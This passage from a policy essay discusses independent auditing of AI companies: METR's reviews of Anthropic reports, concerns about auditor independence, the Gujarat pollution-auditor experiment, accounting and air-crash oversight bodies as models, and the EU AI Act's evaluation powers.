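Audits have worked better elsewhere. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs, and named the companies whose programs did badly on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), those companies' error rates for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The named companies might have improved anyway, but being named seems to have helped. The auditors needed only black-box access because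 anyone could see when an answer was wrong.

METR's reviews have had some effect on the reports they examine. METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report. A better-argued report is useful, but it does not necessarily make the model safer.

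### Auditors whom the company can send home

In September, before METR's team started work, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too closely tied to the people it would be checking, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

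Depending on a company's goodwill can influence even an auditor who takes no money from it. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions about OpenAI, but wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. AVERI also has ties to the industry. The Decoder reports that its donors include employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage described as people "who know where the bodies are buried".

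Few people outside this circle know how to test the most advanced models, which is a good reason to use METR now but not to let companies choose their auditors indefinitely. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

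AI companies could pay into a similar fund. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at their two highest levels, and would limit moves between auditing and industry jobs. Rechecking an audit would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the smoke from the same chimney, because no comparable instrument exists for misalignment.

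Auditors also lack agreed standards. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its own risk thresholds, including the one for automated AI research, so the company was revising a standard that METR was about to apply. An outside body should at least have to approve such changes, though new evidence may justify them. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts. The new body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also warn that audits could become box-ticking, and New York's experience suggests this can happen quickly.

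An auditor like METR can publish its findings but cannot punish anyone, and bad publicity may not matter much to a company whose customers have few alternatives. Investigators do not need to impose penalties themselves, though, if another body can act on what they find. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can legally demand evidence but can only recommend changes, while a separate regulator can ground aircraft. Manufacturers' engineers help the board establish the facts but take no part in its analysis. Courts cannot use its reports as evidence in claims for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, though victims must prove liability by other means.

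The EU has part of such a system. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model. A company that refuses risks a fine. In the payments case, the regulator has authority over the bank but may have none over the model's supplier. The regulator could still forbid banks to use agents for this kind of work unless their suppliers agree in advance to preserve the model and its full transcripts, and to admit an investigator the regulator chooses.
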